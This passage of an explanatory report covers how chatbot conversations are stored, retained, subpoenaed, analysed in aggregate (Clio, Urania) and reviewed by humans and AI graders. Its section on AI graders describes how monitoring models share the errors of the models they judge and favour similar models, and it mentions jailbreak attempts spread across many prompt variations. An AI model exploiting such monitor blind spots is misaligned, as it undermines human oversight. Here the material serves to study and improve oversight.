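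WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data in any way, but that it was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. None of these reports identifies users' chats among the stolen files. But OpenAI's statement covers only its own users, and a screenshot of a rater's computer could show whatever task was open.

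Contractors have had the clearest losses so far. Those on Meta's projects also could not log hours while Meta paused the work.

Most of the controls in the table restrict raters, so they would do little against someone who steals a vendor's passwords. A vendor can limit the damage by having raters view conversations on the developer's servers and keeping no copies or screenshots. A thief who copied the vendor's files would then get no conversations, though stolen passwords might still give access to some.

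### How long the copies last

The retention periods below are for consumer accounts. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy* (2026), and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The Google column is based on Christakis's February 2026 comparison.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have read remain |
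| De-identified copy for training | No period given | Up to 5 years | Unclear |
| Chat a reviewer has read | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |
| Chat with a safety flag or ban | No fixed period | 2 years for the text, 7 for the safety scores | Unclear |
| Chat with feedback | No separate period given | 5 years | Up to 3 years if a reviewer reads it |

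Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, which makes it harder for a reviewer to learn whose they are. It also means that users can't delete those chats by deleting their account activity. OpenAI can also keep chats after a user deletes them if it has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account. It promises not to re-identify them unless the law requires it.

Christakis notes that at Anthropic, deleting a chat overrides the five-year retention period. The company presumably has to keep a link between each chat and its training copy so that it can delete both. A developer therefore has to choose between cutting the link, which protects the user from insiders, and keeping it, which lets the user delete the copy. It could keep the link in a separate system that raters can't open, but that system would be a valuable target for hackers.

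If a user uploads a letter from her midwife and ChatGPT saves it to her file library, deleting the chat does not delete the letter. If Anthropic's software flags a chat, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for it for up to seven.

Deleting a chat also can't undo training on it. Anthropic states that deleted chats stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models. A model may occasionally reproduce text it learned from, and Christakis describes research in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book. That figure is a poor guide to the vet's risk, because the researchers could prompt the model with known passages from a famous book, whereas a stranger would not know how her message began. Google tested its Gemini 2 models and found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised.

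### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve them, including those in chats that users had deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and many developers' accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose data OpenAI never stored.

OpenAI opposed the order. It said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that its obligation to keep new data had ended on 26 September. It still held some chats from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open. A chat that a user deleted in May, expecting it to be gone by the end of June, could therefore still have been on OpenAI's servers in October.

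The newspaper also demanded 20 million conversations, which OpenAI opposed in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). They were randomly sampled from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, and were a different set from the preserved ones. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order limits who can read them, but still allows access to lawyers and experts for a company the users had never dealt with.

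The case shows that a court order can override a company's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Deleting chats was still worthwhile, because if a user deleted a 2023 chat in early 2024, OpenAI should have erased it before the preservation order, unless it had already kept a de-identified copy.

Courts can also get chats without involving the developer. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* identified a dozen court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from searches of users' own devices.

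### Keeping nothing at all

Courts and hackers can't obtain a chat that no longer exists. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes two services designed not to keep chats. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a request only to answer it and does not let Apple see the content. Meta has begun to offer a similar "Incognito Chat". Apple's protection ends if the user sends the request on to ChatGPT.

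Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive subjects, with no use of conversations for training or advertising, strict retention limits, very little human review, and encryption to enforce the limits. This would suit the vet's question about X-rays, but it would also make a dangerous answer much harder for the developer to find unless she reported it.

Short retention can also hide misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, whichever platform the customer used (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, software checks the stored text by default, and staff can read it only through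 a controlled route, for example after it has been flagged.

Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and the company later dropped it for two of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. CX Today advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals, since a company could delete the prompts but keep these other records.

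### Clio and the analysis of groups

Developers can learn what people use a chatbot for without having staff read the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Anthropic's early system for this in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones.
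3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
4. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

An analyst might then see "help with emails to employers about pregnancy" and its share of all chats, but not the vet's email. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs.

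When Pham and colleagues recreated parts of Clio, some summaries from the early steps contained names that the model had failed to recognise. The minimum group size and the final check should catch many of these, but the final check uses the same kind of model and may miss the same names.

The minimum group size also hides rare problems. If a system analyses a million chats and drops every group with fewer than 500, a fault that affects 300 people will not appear as a group of its own. A description of what users asked does not show whether the answers were right, either.

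Later systems have used similar methods for different purposes. Christakis describes one at Anthropic that detects abuse by combining summaries of one account's chats. This can reveal a pattern that no single chat would show, but the result describes one person, so a minimum group size can't protect them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. When they linked usage to people's jobs, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

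Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) added a mathematical guarantee in *Urania* that limits how much any one conversation can change the published summaries. It relies on differential privacy, the method described earlier for rewriting text. They then tested whether an attack could tell if a particular conversation had been in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is a guess and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against the new system and 0.58 against a version without the guarantee. The second score is also low, so grouping alone had already removed most of the information that attack could use.

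### AI graders in place of human readers

An AI grader can read every eligible conversation and judge each answer, which group analysis can't do. For some tasks, AI graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers to health questions met criteria that physicians had written. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more than the average physician did. Agreement is weaker on borderline answers, such as the chatbot responses in *BabelSafe*.

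The larger problem is that a grader may share the chatbot's mistakes. If both learned that a lead apron makes X-rays safe in pregnancy, the grader will approve that dangerous answer every time. As with human raters, a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each grader misses 10% of dangerous answers and the second misses half of those the first missed, 5% will get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

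AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges also favour models similar to themselves. A grader from another developer may therefore be a better check than a newer model from the same developer, but using one would require sending users' chats to another company.

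In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to test a new way of training models to be safe. The share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 17.4% to 90.8%. Because the training examples included answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o might have favoured answers in a similar style. People also judged the answers, and their judgements supported the result, which makes this bias a less likely explanation.

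### A worked review design

Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot gives pregnant users dangerous advice about hazards at work. It could combine these safeguards as follows, with invented numbers:

1. **Invented conversations.** Staff write 500 conversations about X-rays, solvents, heavy lifting and similar hazards. Occupational health nurses rate the answers, and the developer fixes the faults they find.
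2. **AI grading.** Software selects 100,000 real conversations about health at work from users who have agreed to human review. A grader flags 500 of them and passes the rest.
3. **Preparation.** The developer takes 200 flagged conversations and 1,000 random ones that the grader passed. Software rewrites identifying details, removes the kind of memory summary that Constantin described, and keeps only the messages that affect the answer.
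4. **Human reading.** Two nurses from another region read each conversation in a secure workspace on the developer's servers. They are paid by the hour and can close a chat if they think they know the user.
5. **Deletion.** The developer deletes the working copies after 30 days. For each fault, it keeps the nurses' reasons and an invented conversation that produces the same bad answer.

Suppose the nurses find that 120 of the 200 flagged answers they read are dangerous, which suggests about 300 among all 500 flagged. They also find two dangerous answers among the 1,000 they read that the grader passed, which suggests about 200 among all 99,500 it passed. The grader would then have caught only about 60% of the dangerous answers. But with just two missed cases to go on, the total missed could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to about 720, so the share caught could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.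 Reading another few thousand passed conversations would narrow the range but intrude on more users' privacy.

Nurses read 1,200 of the 100,000 conversations. If the software left an identifying detail in 5% of conversations, the nurses would see 60 of these, compared with 5,000 if they had read all 100,000. At ten minutes per reading, the work takes 400 hours and costs $20,000 at $50 an hour.

Some risks remain. The software may remove the one message that made an answer dangerous, and both nurses may miss a convincing error. One of them may recognise the vet from her job and say nothing. Users who refused human review may have problems that never appear in the sample. Hackers could steal the working copies during the 30 days, or a court could order the developer to keep them longer. If a conversation suggests someone is in immediate danger, a nurse will have to escalate it, and the developer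 may then look up whose account it came from.
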